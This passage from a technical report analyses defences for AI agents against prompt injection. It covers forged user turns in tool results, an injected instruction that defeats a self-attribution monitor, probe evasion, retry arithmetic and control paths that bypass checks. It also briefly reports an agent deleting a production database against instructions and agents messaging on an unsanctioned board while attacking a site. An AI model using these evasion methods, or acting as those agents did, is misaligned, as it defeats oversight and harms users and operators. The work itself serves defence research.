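The strongest attacks forge both kinds of cue. Edelman and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo's office tasks. They added a fake continuation of the conversation to a tool result, and in that continuation the user appeared to request the attacker's task.

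An attack like this can fail because the model recognises that the user didn't write the request, or because it would refuse or fail the task no matter who asked. A control experiment isolated the first reason by having the real user ask for the attacker's task after the agent had finished the original one. Dividing the injection rate by the control rate shows how closely the model's response to the fake user matched its response to the real one.

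They also built a simpler test bed with tasks involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control. The attacker's tasks came from the same pool as the user's, so each was something a user might ask for.

| Model | AgentDojo: real user asks | AgentDojo: injection | Ratio | Test bed: injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% | 100% |
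| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | not reported | not reported | not reported | 98.5% |

Opus 5's ratio exceeds 100% only by an amount within the margin of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model below 95% in the test bed, but its AgentDojo ratio shows it isn't generally resistant.

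The AgentDojo figures assume that the attacker can put any characters into a tool result. By default, AgentDojo *escapes* tool results, meaning it rewrites characters that could be mistaken for formatting. With that default format, the attack on Opus 5 failed, but GPT-5.4's ratio was still 86.6%. When Edelman and colleagues switched to JSON and escaped the line breaks and quotation marks in the attack, the ratios were 83.6% for Opus 5 and 82.6% for GPT-5.4. Escaping can therefore stop a particular forgery, but it isn't a dependable defence.

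### Training against one kind of cue

A provider could train a model to answer correctly when it sees spoofing attacks. Edelman and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that got every spoofed case wrong in their attribution test. They trained one copy against misleading content and another against imitation markers, then tested both on held-out attacks. The table shows how often each version identified the role correctly.

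| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned to resist the kind of attack it had trained on, with little or no transfer to the other kind. Results from a very small model that Edelman and colleagues trained from scratch suggest why. After normal training, the model relied on content, and training against misleading content shifted it towards structure. But neither stage included imitation markers, so the model did not learn to tell them from real ones. It became more vulnerable to fake structure as its vulnerability to fake content fell. This may help explain why frontier models that resist many injections still accept forged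 user turns.

### Asking the model who sent a passage

The simplest way to find out which role a model infers for a passage is to ask the model. In *self-attribution*, the monitor quotes part of a tool result and asks the model whether the user sent it. If the model attributes the passage to the user, the monitor raises an alarm, because the software's record shows that it came from a tool.

With Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, this monitor caught every injection in the basic test and raised no false alarms on clean conversations. Edelman and colleagues then added an instruction to the injected text telling the model to answer any question about a message's source by saying it came from a tool. Detection fell to 0% on Gemma and 25% on Qwen. The monitor relied on answers from a model the attacker was already influencing. It also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to answer extra questions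 about each tool result.

### Reading the inferred role from activations

A linear probe avoids the question and reads the activations directly. Edelman and colleagues built theirs in these steps:

1. They generated artificial conversations with real special tokens and a plausible order of turns, but filled the messages with random tokens.
2. They ran the model on these conversations and recorded the activations from every layer for a sample of tokens.
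3. They trained a probe to distinguish tokens in tool messages from tokens in user and assistant messages.
4. To check a new tool result, they ran the probe on every token in it.
5. They took the highest score of any token and compared it with a threshold.

Let $h_t$ be the activations at token $t$, and $w$ and $b$ the probe's learned weights and offset, with the sign chosen so that a higher score means less like tool output. The rule for a message $m$ is

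$$\text{alarm}(m) \iff \text{recorded role of } m \text{ is tool, and } \max_{t \in m}\,(w \cdot h_t + b) > \tau.$$

Using the highest score prevents an attacker from hiding a forged request in a long, harmless document, which would lower an average.

The probe's training data contained no attacks and no meaningful sentences. Edelman and colleagues were surprised that random tokens worked best. A plausible reason is that random text gives no hint of its role, so the probe has to learn the signal that the model derives from the real role boundaries. A successful forgery inside a tool result produces much the same signal.

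On both models, the probe detected over 99% of spoofed messages with no false positives. It outperformed both probes trained on examples of injections and the best of more than 100 probes trained using Ye and colleagues' method. It also caught all injections that told the model how to answer questions about their source.

The test counted only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts. That is reasonable for a detector of role confusion, but the result isn't the detection rate for all injections. The zero false-alarm rate may also not hold on new data, because it is a point on a curve drawn from the test data. The test included 2,156 clean runs and conversations. If the threshold sat just above the highest clean score, another clean case from the same mix would have about a 1 in 2,157 chance of exceeding it. At that rate, a million harmless messages would produce about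 460 false alarms, which could outnumber the real attacks.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, got much weaker results from a role probe adapted from Ye and colleagues. They compared 2,000 injections with 1,000 harmless inputs on each of two open models. The probe's AUC was 0.707 on Qwen and 0.770 on Gemma, rising to 0.822 and 0.802 for attacks that succeeded. Their probe measured resemblance to system text instead of user text, so this wasn't a test of Edelman and colleagues' probe. Some of the attacks also gave the model orders without posing as anyone. The higher AUCs for successful attacks still fit the idea that role confusion helps an injection work.

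### Where there is no mismatch to find

The comparison works only if the software recorded the right role. In He and colleagues' delegation attacks, the harness labelled the attacker's task as a user message, so the recorded and inferred roles would match and a probe would flag nothing. The same applies to every request to the company's Payments agent, including those in Cases A and B.

If the company recorded the Coordinator as the source of each task and compared the inferred role with that record, legitimate payments would also trigger the alarm, because the Payments agent is supposed to act on the Coordinator's tasks much as it would on a user's.

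A probe is more useful on the Reader. Suppliers' emails enter its context as tool results, and it should never treat them as the user's words. If an email contained a forged user turn, the probe could flag it before the Reader acted. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the probe detects only role spoofing, so it would miss an email that persuaded the Reader to do something without imitating another role. The altered account in Case C and the outdated approval in Case D don't require spoofing either.

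The company also needs access to the activations, so it can add a probe only to a model it runs itself. If it uses a model through a provider's interface, the provider would have to run the probe.

### Attackers who know about the probe

The instruction that defeated self-attribution targeted the model's answers, not its activations. Edelman and colleagues report no test in which an attacker optimised text against the probe, and Gupta and Tembey didn't give their attackers the detectors' scores.

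Developers of related probes, which look for injections or a change of task, have tried such attacks and are fairly optimistic about the results. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) wrote two attacks by hand in *Get my drift?*, one of which told the model to lie about its new instructions, and suspected that their probe would not be easy to evade. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) optimised injections to both evade their probe and control the model. The probe still missed few of them, and they suggest that the two goals may conflict. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave attackers access to their probes' scores in *BASIS* and report that the defence against successful injections remained strong.

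To evade a role probe, an attacker's text would have to register as tool output while the model obeyed it as a user's request. These goals may not conflict, because a signal that a probe can read doesn't necessarily control behaviour. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a probe could recognise an attack in Qwen3-4B from the first layer onwards, but replacing the activations had little effect on whether the model complied until layer 19 of 36. An attacker might therefore be able to change what the probe reads without affecting whether the model complies. A probe at the late layer with the most influence over compliance coped better with disguised spelling than probes at early layers, but the spelling wasn't disguised to evade the probe. Until someone tests a role probe against attacks designed to evade it, its near-perfect scores apply only to attackers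 who haven't adapted to it.

### Probes in Anthropic's products

Some providers already run probes on their own models. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says many of its products use "prompt injection probes", which inspect tool results before the model acts and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. Anthropic doesn't describe them as role probes.

In tests on coding tasks with extended thinking, the probes reduced the share of successful attacks on Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%. The number of scenarios with at least one success fell from 13 to 4 out of 40. In computer-use tests, the rate fell from 0.54% to 0.25% with thinking but rose from 0.39% to 0.43% without it. Anthropic attributes that rise, a difference of one attack in 2,800, to noise. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack succeeded when Anthropic combined the probes with a classifier that blocks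 dangerous actions, but this doesn't show how much the probes contributed. The automated attacker in the coding tests had practised on earlier models, so the coding results are weak evidence of how well the probes would work against an attacker who has adapted to Opus 5 and its probes.

Even without probes, these rates are far below the 100% that Edelman and colleagues measured for Opus 5 in their test bed. The two tests used different attacks, tool result formatting and requests. Anthropic tested malicious instructions, which a model may refuse without working out who sent them. Edelman and colleagues used tasks that a real user might want done, such as wiring an invoice's total to an outside account. Anthropic's low rates are therefore not evidence that Opus 5 can tell a supplier's forged payment request from a real one sent by the accounts manager.

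## Why a policy check can be deterministic and a classifier's verdict is probabilistic

Every probe and text classifier has an error rate, while Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that FORGE never lets a denied action run. This difference seems to come from randomness. A language model acting as a judge normally *samples* its answer, picking each word at random according to the probabilities it computes, so it may block a message once and allow the same message later. A policy check gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input.

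But an owner can turn sampling off, so that the model always picks the most probable word. PromptGuard 2 doesn't sample, because it only computes a score and compares it with a threshold. Rounding differences between machines can still shift a score slightly, but this matters only if the score is right at the threshold. Otherwise such classifiers give the same verdicts on the same inputs, even when those verdicts are wrong. Conversely, the company could write a rule that holds one payment in ten at random for a manual check. That rule would treat identical payments differently without estimating anything.

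### What each check decides

A policy check computes a property of recorded facts. In Case B, it looks for a matching approval in the register, which either holds one or doesn't. A classifier estimates something that nobody recorded, such as whether the writer of an email means harm or whether the user still needs a service. With $D$ for the recorded facts, $x$ for a message and $Y$ for the unrecorded truth about it (1 if hostile, 0 if not), the two verdicts are

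$$v = f(D) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{Y} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g(x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the software computes $f$ correctly, $v$ is the correct answer under the policy. But $\hat{Y}$ may differ from $Y$ even if the software computes the score $g$ correctly.

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, distinguishes how precisely a policy is defined from how firmly it is enforced. Code can enforce a list of forbidden words exactly, but a ban on hateful speech needs a trained model. Even a precise policy can be weakly enforced. In one incident Baracaldo describes, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. Those instructions were only text in the model's context, which Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. An access rule could have blocked the deletion. Code can't exactly enforce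 a vague policy such as "no suspicious payments", so someone must first replace it with a different, precise policy, such as "no payments without a matching approval".

The case for calling one verdict deterministic and the other probabilistic rests on four premises:

1. The policy verdict depends only on facts that trusted code recorded.
2. If every relevant action passes through the check and the facts are accurate, an action that the policy denies never runs.
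3. Hostile intent and the user's real needs are not among those facts.
4. A classifier's error rate holds for the kind of messages on which someone measured it, and an attacker chooses which messages to send.

### Requirements that a monitor can enforce

Even with perfect records, a monitor can't enforce every requirement. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that observe a program's steps and stop it just before a step that would break the policy. Such a monitor has only the steps so far, without any information about what the program will do next or might have done instead. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only *safety properties*, which are requirements that some bad thing never happens. With $\Gamma$ for the set of acceptable runs, $\sigma$ for a run, $\sigma[..i]$ for its first $i$ steps and $\rho$ for any continuation, a safety property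 satisfies

$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \; \forall \rho : \; \sigma[..i]\,\rho \notin \Gamma.$$

Every unacceptable run reaches a step after which no continuation could make it acceptable. In Basin's (2012) summary of the conditions, the sequence of actions must be enough to show whether a run complies, and nothing bad may happen at any stage of a compliant run.

The ban on unapproved payments is a safety property because a run becomes unacceptable the moment an agent attempts one. A requirement that the company eventually pay every approved invoice is not a safety property, because an unpaid invoice could always be paid at the next step, so no monitor can identify a step at which the requirement has failed. A 30-day deadline would create such a step, but the monitor still couldn't prevent the failure, because stopping an agent doesn't stop time from passing. Schneider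 makes both points about access to a shared resource.

Information-flow requirements are unenforceable for another reason. Whether a secret influenced an email depends partly on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only one run. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent leaks instead enforce a stricter rule that, if followed, rules out a leak. FORGE's taint rule is an example. It can block an email even if the confidential file had no effect on the wording, so some of the useful work FORGE blocks is lost because the rule is stricter than the requirement it replaces.

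When FORGE blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent and lets the agent continue, whereas Schneider's monitors stop the program. Schneider's result still applies to FORGE, because Schneider found that letting a monitor choose between the two responses doesn't change which policies it can enforce.

There is also a mathematical argument for checking actions instead of the text that leads to them. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) applies the classic result that no algorithm can determine from the text of an arbitrary program whether it will ever perform a given harmful action, such as deleting a file. A monitor that can observe and stop every action only has to recognise the deletion when the program attempts it, so it can block every deletion and nothing else.

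That theorem assumes no limit on the length of the text, and Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed maximum length an exact check exists in principle. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why classifiers misjudge emails. A more ordinary problem is that a supplier's email often doesn't contain the information a classifier needs to judge it.

### Facts that began as estimates

A recorded fact can be an estimate. The company's register shows exactly which account number the manager entered for a supplier, but the evidence that the account belongs to the supplier is a phone call. A policy check applies the entry exactly, so it repeats any mistake made in the call. SEAgent has the same weakness, because a wrong label on a tool affects every later verdict about it.

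A policy check can be deterministic even when its rules come from a language model, whose output is probabilistic. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025), a review of defences against instructions injected through outside content, calls policy-based defences deterministic once their rules are fixed, but all four that it evaluates use a language model to write or improve those rules. When a model translates a policy before deployment, as with FORGE and NOMOS, people can test the result. Palumbo and colleagues contrast this with Conseca, a system in which a model writes a new policy for each task at run time. Code can then enforce that policy exactly, but nothing guarantees that the policy matches what the user wanted.

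These objections weaken the first premise, but the two kinds of check still differ. A wrong label or rule stays in a file where somebody can find and correct it. A classifier makes a new estimate for every message, using text that the attacker may have written.

The second premise holds only if agents can neither bypass the check nor change it. Schneider requires that the monitor's input match what the program really does, and that the program be unable to alter the monitor's state or rules. An agent that could edit the register could satisfy the rule for Case B by entering its own approval. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee does not cover policies that permit such changes.

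The words in a rule also have to cover everything the owner means by them. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if "send" includes every way of sending a message, and some of those may be deep in the system. In the payment system, a refund also moves money, so a rule that covers only the tool named "pay" would miss it.

However, an attacker can't persuade a policy check to waive a rule. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) attributes this to keeping the policies outside the model's context, where a deterministic evaluator enforces them. Its system also *fails closed*, meaning the agent's actions stay blocked if the evaluator hits an error.

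### Purposes that nobody recorded

A monitor seems able to prevent the bad payment in Case D, because the payment happens at a definite moment. The monitor lacks only a record of the cancellation, so what a policy check can decide depends partly on what the owner chooses to record. Ji and colleagues need an oracle in their least-privilege definition because of the same gap in recorded information.

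Asking the manager to confirm each payment also creates a record that they clicked "confirm". The click is good evidence of what they wanted but not proof, since a busy person may confirm without reading.

Hostile intent is harder to record because the person who has it won't disclose it. Suppose an honest supplier and a thief send identical emails announcing a new bank account. A classifier that reads only the email must give both the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them, however good the model is. The company's rule for Case C doesn't require judging intent, because it blocks both payments until the manager has confirmed the new account.

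### Error rates when an attacker writes the messages

A classifier's error rate is an average over the messages in a test. Amer and colleagues show why a low average gives little protection against somebody who selects the messages. Let $\alpha$ be the share of uses that come from an attacker, $\sigma$ the chance that the attacker gets something forbidden past the check, and $\lambda$ the smallest loss when that happens. The expected loss per use is then at least

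$$\alpha \, \sigma \, \lambda,$$

whatever the average error.

In the earlier example, 100 of a million messages were hostile, and the classifier missed 5% of those and flagged 1% of the harmless ones. If each missed message costs the company $5,000, it loses $25,000. If the attackers learn to write messages that get past the classifier 90% of the time, the loss rises to $450,000, but the share of all messages the classifier gets wrong rises only from 1.0004% to 1.0089%. The company would barely notice the change if it tracked only overall accuracy.

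### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If a classifier misses each attempt with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one miss in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If a classifier misses 5% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. That chance passes 50% at 14 attempts and reaches 99% at 90.

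Real attempts are rarely independent. A classifier that doesn't sample gives the same verdict on every copy of an email, so resending a blocked one doesn't help the attacker. But an attacker who finds one message that passes can keep reusing it, even against other companies that run the same classifier with the same threshold. A judge that samples may block a message and then let an identical copy through on a later try.

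Attacks also differ in difficulty. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed repeated attempts to get leading models to answer 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance of at least one success rose with the number of attempts roughly as the formula predicts. The average over all requests rose more slowly for most models, because some requests were so unlikely to succeed on any one attempt that they needed a very large number of attempts.

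Suppose, as an extreme case, that 5% of attack types always fool a classifier and the other 95% never do. The miss rate on a single attempt is still 5%, but an attacker who picks one type at random and keeps using it has only a 5% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts, compared with 64% if the attempts were independent.

Published results for prompt injection show a similar slowdown. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) includes figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, and VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface. These are rates at which attacks succeed against models, not rates at which classifiers miss them. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

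| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

The rate for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts was 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, it was zero even without safeguards, so a rate measured in one setting is weak evidence of the rate in another.

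An attacker who learns from each refusal, as in the benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li, can have a better chance with each attempt, so the independent figure isn't an upper limit either.

Repetition helps an attacker less against a policy check. If an agent requests an unapproved payment 20 times, the check compares each request with the same register and refuses all 20. The attacker can instead use the attempts to look for a gap in the rules. Like a message that fools a repeatable classifier, a gap works every time until somebody closes it.

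### Certified bounds

The fourth premise has exceptions, because some classifiers have a *certified bound*, a proof that the verdict will stay the same for every input in a stated set. The set usually contains slightly changed versions of one input. Suppose changing one word can move a classifier's score by at most 0.1, the threshold for flagging is 0.5, and an attack email scores 0.85. Changing three words can't bring the score below 0.55, so the classifier will flag every version of the email with up to three changed words, including versions chosen by an attacker.

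The bound doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole email. The proof also shows only that the verdict is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier had wrongly scored the original at 0.15, the same reasoning would guarantee that it also passed every version with up to three changed words.

Some checks are exact for every possible input, but they answer simpler questions. Amer and colleagues give the example of a list of banned phrases, which code can search for in any text without error. They also describe a check that passes only texts on a finite list of acceptable ones, so it never misses anything forbidden. For any stable pattern of traffic, a long enough list keeps wrongful blocking as rare as the owner likes. But somebody has to decide which texts belong on the list, which is the judgement the classifier was supposed to make.

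### Rules that call a classifier

A policy can also contain a classifier. FORGE's rules can call one as a condition. In the OpenClaw deployment, one rule requires that when the user's manager asks when the user is free, the reply gives times but no reasons. No field records whether a sentence contains a reason, so the rule uses a language model to check. In Palumbo and colleagues' example, the first draft mentioned doctor's appointments and a family dinner. The model flagged it, FORGE blocked it, and the second draft gave only times.

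FORGE guarantees here that it won't deliver a reply the model has flagged, but a reply the model misses can still reveal a private reason. Palumbo and colleagues call this kind of check "inherently probabilistic". Checking actions instead of text doesn't help, because the harmful action is delivering a text. Amer and colleagues point out that a monitor must then judge the text before letting it through.

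The same limit applies when the condition is the output of a security tool. In a test with the coding assistant Copilot, FORGE prevented the agent from publishing code until security scans had covered every edit and passed. The agent couldn't satisfy the rule by running the scan before making the edits, or by claiming that it had passed, because the rule used the scanner's real output and the event graph. Code with a flaw that the scanner missed would still satisfy the rule.

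Turning a score into true or false also discards information, since 0.51 and 0.99 may both become "true". Palumbo and colleagues suggest that later versions could carry the uncertainty through the rules. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji and Wang, 2026) describes a guardrail that does this for conversations with a single model. A language model gives each relevant fact a probability, and rules written in ProbLog, a probabilistic logic language, combine these probabilities. If a rule needs two independent facts with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, its conclusion has a probability of 0.56.

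On the XSTest benchmark, PL-Guard reduced the share of unsafe requests that the model complied with from 22.0% to 0.5%, compared with 6.0% for a language model acting as judge. But PL-Guard also refused 14.4% of harmless requests, compared with 5.2% for the judge. Its explicit rules let people inspect each reasoning step, but the verdict is still an estimate because its inputs are estimates.

How much damage a fooled classifier can do depends on where it sits in the policy. The company could add either of these lines to its rules:

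```
Deny(a)        :- PaymentCall(a), LooksFraudulent(a).
HasApproval(a) :- PaymentCall(a), LooksApproved(a).
```

If an attacker fools the classifier in the first line, the classifier doesn't deny the request, but the register check still applies. In the second line, a fooled classifier's verdict stands in for the approval missing from the register, so Case B succeeds. The first line fits Schneider's finding that monitors used together enforce all of their policies, so adding a monitor can forbid more runs but can't permit one that an existing monitor forbids.

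### Conformity to the policy

If the conditions on mediation and facts hold, a deterministic check guarantees conformity to the written policy, but not that the policy is good. For example, NOMOS's mistranslated rule about overdue telecom bills was repeatable, and the payment in Case D conforms to the company's rules.

A system can conform to a policy without being useful. Schneider observes that forbidding more runs never breaks a safety property, and that in the extreme case the policy forbids everything. A payment system that never paid anyone would satisfy all the rules for Cases B and C, but the company's insurance would lapse. Amer and colleagues similarly note that guardrails on text may withhold a warning that somebody needed.

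An owner can therefore promise that no payment leaves through the payment tool without a matching approval in the register, and an auditor can test that promise by comparing the bank's records with the register. The same grounds don't justify a promise that the system never makes a fraudulent payment. For requirements that depend on meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate and the pattern of use and kind of attacker for which it should hold.

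## Combining the checks and measuring the result

The company needs both kinds of check, because the register rule can't catch Case D and a classifier would miss some attacks like Case B. It has to decide which check runs first and what to do when they disagree, and it has to measure whether the combination works.

### The order of the checks

The identity check runs first on each message between agents because the later checks depend on it. A route rule needs the sender's name, and a judge needs the sender's verified role to compare a request with the sender's job. The policy check comes next because it is fast and blocks messages that a written rule forbids before a model has to read them. The content score comes last because it takes the most compute and makes the most mistakes.

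Kachuee and colleagues follow much the same order in MAS-Guard. For each message between agents, the Control Plane takes these steps:

1. It looks up the sender and the receiver in the owner's list of agents and finds their charters.
2. It checks the route. A forbidden route stops the message, and the owner chooses what happens on a route that nobody listed.
3. It runs every other check that applies to this type of event. Ordinary code checks the message's format and the agents' declared capabilities, and a language model checks the content against the topics that the charters allow or forbid.
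4. It combines the verdicts into one response.

Messages on allowed routes still go through the content checks. The lookup in step 1 is weaker than a real identity check because it finds a name without verifying it. MAS-Guard leaves authentication to other software, so the company would still need its tokens.

Agents whose software exposes their inner steps also get a local guard. It uses a language model to check user messages and tool results for injected instructions, and to look for consequential tool calls that don't fit the user's task.

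The owner can set a deadline for the checks, which was 45 seconds in most tests. If the checks take longer, MAS-Guard cancels the unfinished ones, records the timeout and delivers the message. That may suit a chat assistant, but a payment system should block the message instead, because otherwise an attacker could get past the checks by slowing them down.

### Choosing a response

A check that finds a violation doesn't always have to stop the message. MAS-Guard has four responses:

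- *Allow* lets the event go ahead unchanged.
- *Reflection* gives the agent feedback so that it can correct itself.
- *Confirmation* pauses the event until the user approves it.
- *Block* stops the event.

The owner assigns a response to each check in advance. The company would block a payment that has no approval in the register. It could return feedback when a request lacks an invoice number, and ask the manager when an approved invoice has a new account number. A classifier alarm about Case D should also go to the manager, because a false alarm then takes a minute of the manager's time instead of leaving a bill unpaid.

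Feedback that explains a rule can help an attacker, because a compromised agent learns what to change. The company might therefore explain a missing field but give no reason when it refuses a false role claim. In the ServiceNow attack, the attacker could answer the agent's requests for confirmation, so the company's requests must reach the manager through a channel that neither agents nor outsiders can write to.

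When checks disagree, MAS-Guard applies the strictest verdict. From strictest to most lenient, the verdicts are block, confirmation, reflection, and allow. Kachuee and colleagues chose this rule because code can apply it consistently, without another model to settle disputes. The rule also prevents one check's "allow" from cancelling another's "block", as deny-overrides does in FORGE. Under a majority vote, two fooled classifiers could outvote the register and let Case B through.

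False alarms add up across checks, as they do across messages. If three independent checks each wrongly stop 1% of harmless messages, together they stop about 3%. A check that raises many false alarms should therefore trigger feedback or confirmation instead of a block.

### MAS-Guard on six benchmarks

Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard on 6,615 hostile and 1,850 harmless cases from six benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks involve several agents:

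- *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers attacks that spread from one agent to the next.
- *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) includes impersonation, collusion and injected instructions.
- AgentLeak tests whether private data leaks between agents or out of the system.
- OmniLeak, which Kachuee and colleagues rebuilt from a published description, has a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent.

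The other two each test a single agent. Agent Security Bench uses injected instructions and poisoned memory, and OverThink plants puzzles in documents to make a model do unnecessary reasoning.

| Agent model | Attack success, no guard | Attack success, MAS-Guard | Harmless-task score, no guard | Harmless-task score, MAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.1% | 4.8% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
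| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30.6% | 4.2% | 50.7% | 50.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 30.9% | 8.8% | 59.0% | 58.4% |

MAS-Guard had the lowest overall attack success of the methods tested with each model, including LlamaFirewall, which only lowered it to 22.1% with GPT-5.6-Terra. But the overall figure is a poor measure of role hijacking, because it weights each benchmark by its number of cases, and 2,324 of them come from OverThink, where the attacker claims no role and causes no unauthorised action. OverThink accounted for more than half of MAS-Guard's reduction from 27.1% to 4.8%. On the four multi-agent benchmarks alone, the same weighting gives a smaller but still large reduction, from about 14.0% to 5.0%.

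The tests also had no person to answer requests for confirmation, so MAS-Guard withheld every action that needed confirmation. A real manager would approve some of those actions, which would allow some legitimate work to proceed and let some attacks through.

### What each layer contributed

Kachuee and colleagues switched the layers on and off with GPT-5.6-Terra to isolate each layer's effect. The last column below applies their weighting to the four multi-agent benchmarks.

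| Checks switched on | Attack success, all six | Attack success, multi-agent only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 14.0% |
| Deterministic (routes, formats, capabilities) | 26.4% | 13.3% |
| Semantic (message content against charters) | 21.7% | 5.5% |
| Local guard | 7.8% | 10.8% |
| Local guard and deterministic | 7.7% | 10.4% |
| Local guard and semantic | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| All three | 4.8% | 5.0% |

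Across all six benchmarks, the local guard seems to account for most of the reduction in attack success, and adding semantic checks lowers the success rate from 7.8% to 5.1%. On the multi-agent benchmarks, the semantic checks account for most of the reduction. In one TAMAS attack, for example, someone claiming to be a director of e-learning expanded a task about one student's quiz into a request for every student's records. The local guard and the format and capability checks allowed the request, but the semantic check blocked it because the charter did not give anyone that authority.

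With the deterministic checks alone, overall attack success fell only from 27.1% to 26.4%. That drop is partly noise, because more than half of it came from OverThink, where the owner's policy contained no rules for these checks to enforce. When the checks were added to the other two layers, overall attack success fell from 5.1% to 4.8%, which is also within the margins of error.

The main reason is that most of these attacks, like Case B, used permitted routes, valid formats and tools the agents were supposed to have.

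The result doesn't show that deterministic checks are weak in general. These policies did not record where a request came from or whether anyone had approved it, and those facts decide Cases B and C. Some checks were also set loosely or switched off. On ACIArena, MAS-Guard let messages through on unlisted routes because the agent frameworks produced such routes. On Agent Security Bench, it did not check capabilities.

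Tracking the origin of data may add protection. FIDES does this and hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work, so the text can't easily change the plan. With GPT-5.6-Terra, attack success under FIDES was 1.2% on ACIArena and zero on AgentLeak, compared with 11.0% and 5.0% under MAS-Guard. But FIDES did little against Agent Security Bench, where 39.3% of attacks succeeded, and its overall score on harmless tasks fell to 43.3%.

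The semantic checks used unusually good policies. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote the charters from each benchmark's documentation and from sample cases that were not in the test. For ACIArena, the charters forbade agents to reveal the invented identity that the benchmark's attackers try to extract. For AgentLeak, they listed the permitted and forbidden data fields for each case. A company can list its own confidential fields, but it rarely has such a good description of future attacks.

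### Actions that never reach a check

All these figures assume that every message and action passes through the checks. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) measured how far this assumption holds for real controls. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a tool call over the web, a new process or a direct network connection, and compares eight arrangements, from no control, through gateways and checks inside the harness, to a control in the operating system's kernel.

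The measurement works as follows:

1. The test software installs a control and sends one action that the policy must deny. It goes no further until the refusal appears in the log, because a control that hadn't started properly would make every action look like a bypass.
2. It replays 15 fixed actions through a real harness. No language model takes part, so each run attempts the same actions.
3. A separate sensor in the kernel records what actually happened.
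4. The software compares the control's log with the sensor's record. It marks each action as *checked* if the control evaluated it, *bypassed* if it took effect without evaluation, or *prevented* if something outside the policy blocked it.

In one arrangement, the harness checked its own tool calls and a gateway checked those sent over the web. Together they covered all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included writing files, starting processes and opening network connections, took effect with no policy check. ActPlane, a control in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls.

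Toyoda and colleagues ran these two arrangements separately, but on these results the two together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. Adding more gateways or harness checks would not achieve this, because five of the 15 paths bypass everything above the kernel. One of the five is a background process that keeps running after the tool call that started it has ended. A kernel control can observe that process, but it records file names and network addresses, not the tool, the session or the content of a message. It could therefore block a connection to an unknown server, but could not check whether a payment request matched an approval.

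The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the comparison is based on analysis of the designs. Delegation to another agent wasn't tested, but Toyoda and colleagues expect most controls to cover it only if the subagent shares the first agent's tool-handling code or inherits its checks. Guardscope also doesn't measure whether a control makes the right decision, since an action counts as checked even if the control wrongly allows it.

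Agents can also open new communication paths. For example, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board in the July 2026 incident in which they attacked Hugging Face.

The company can adapt the same method for message edges by giving every message an identifier and comparing the check's log with the receiving agents' contexts. Any text from another agent that has no matching log entry reached the receiving agent unchecked. The comparison should also include memory files and shared folders.

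### Building the test sets

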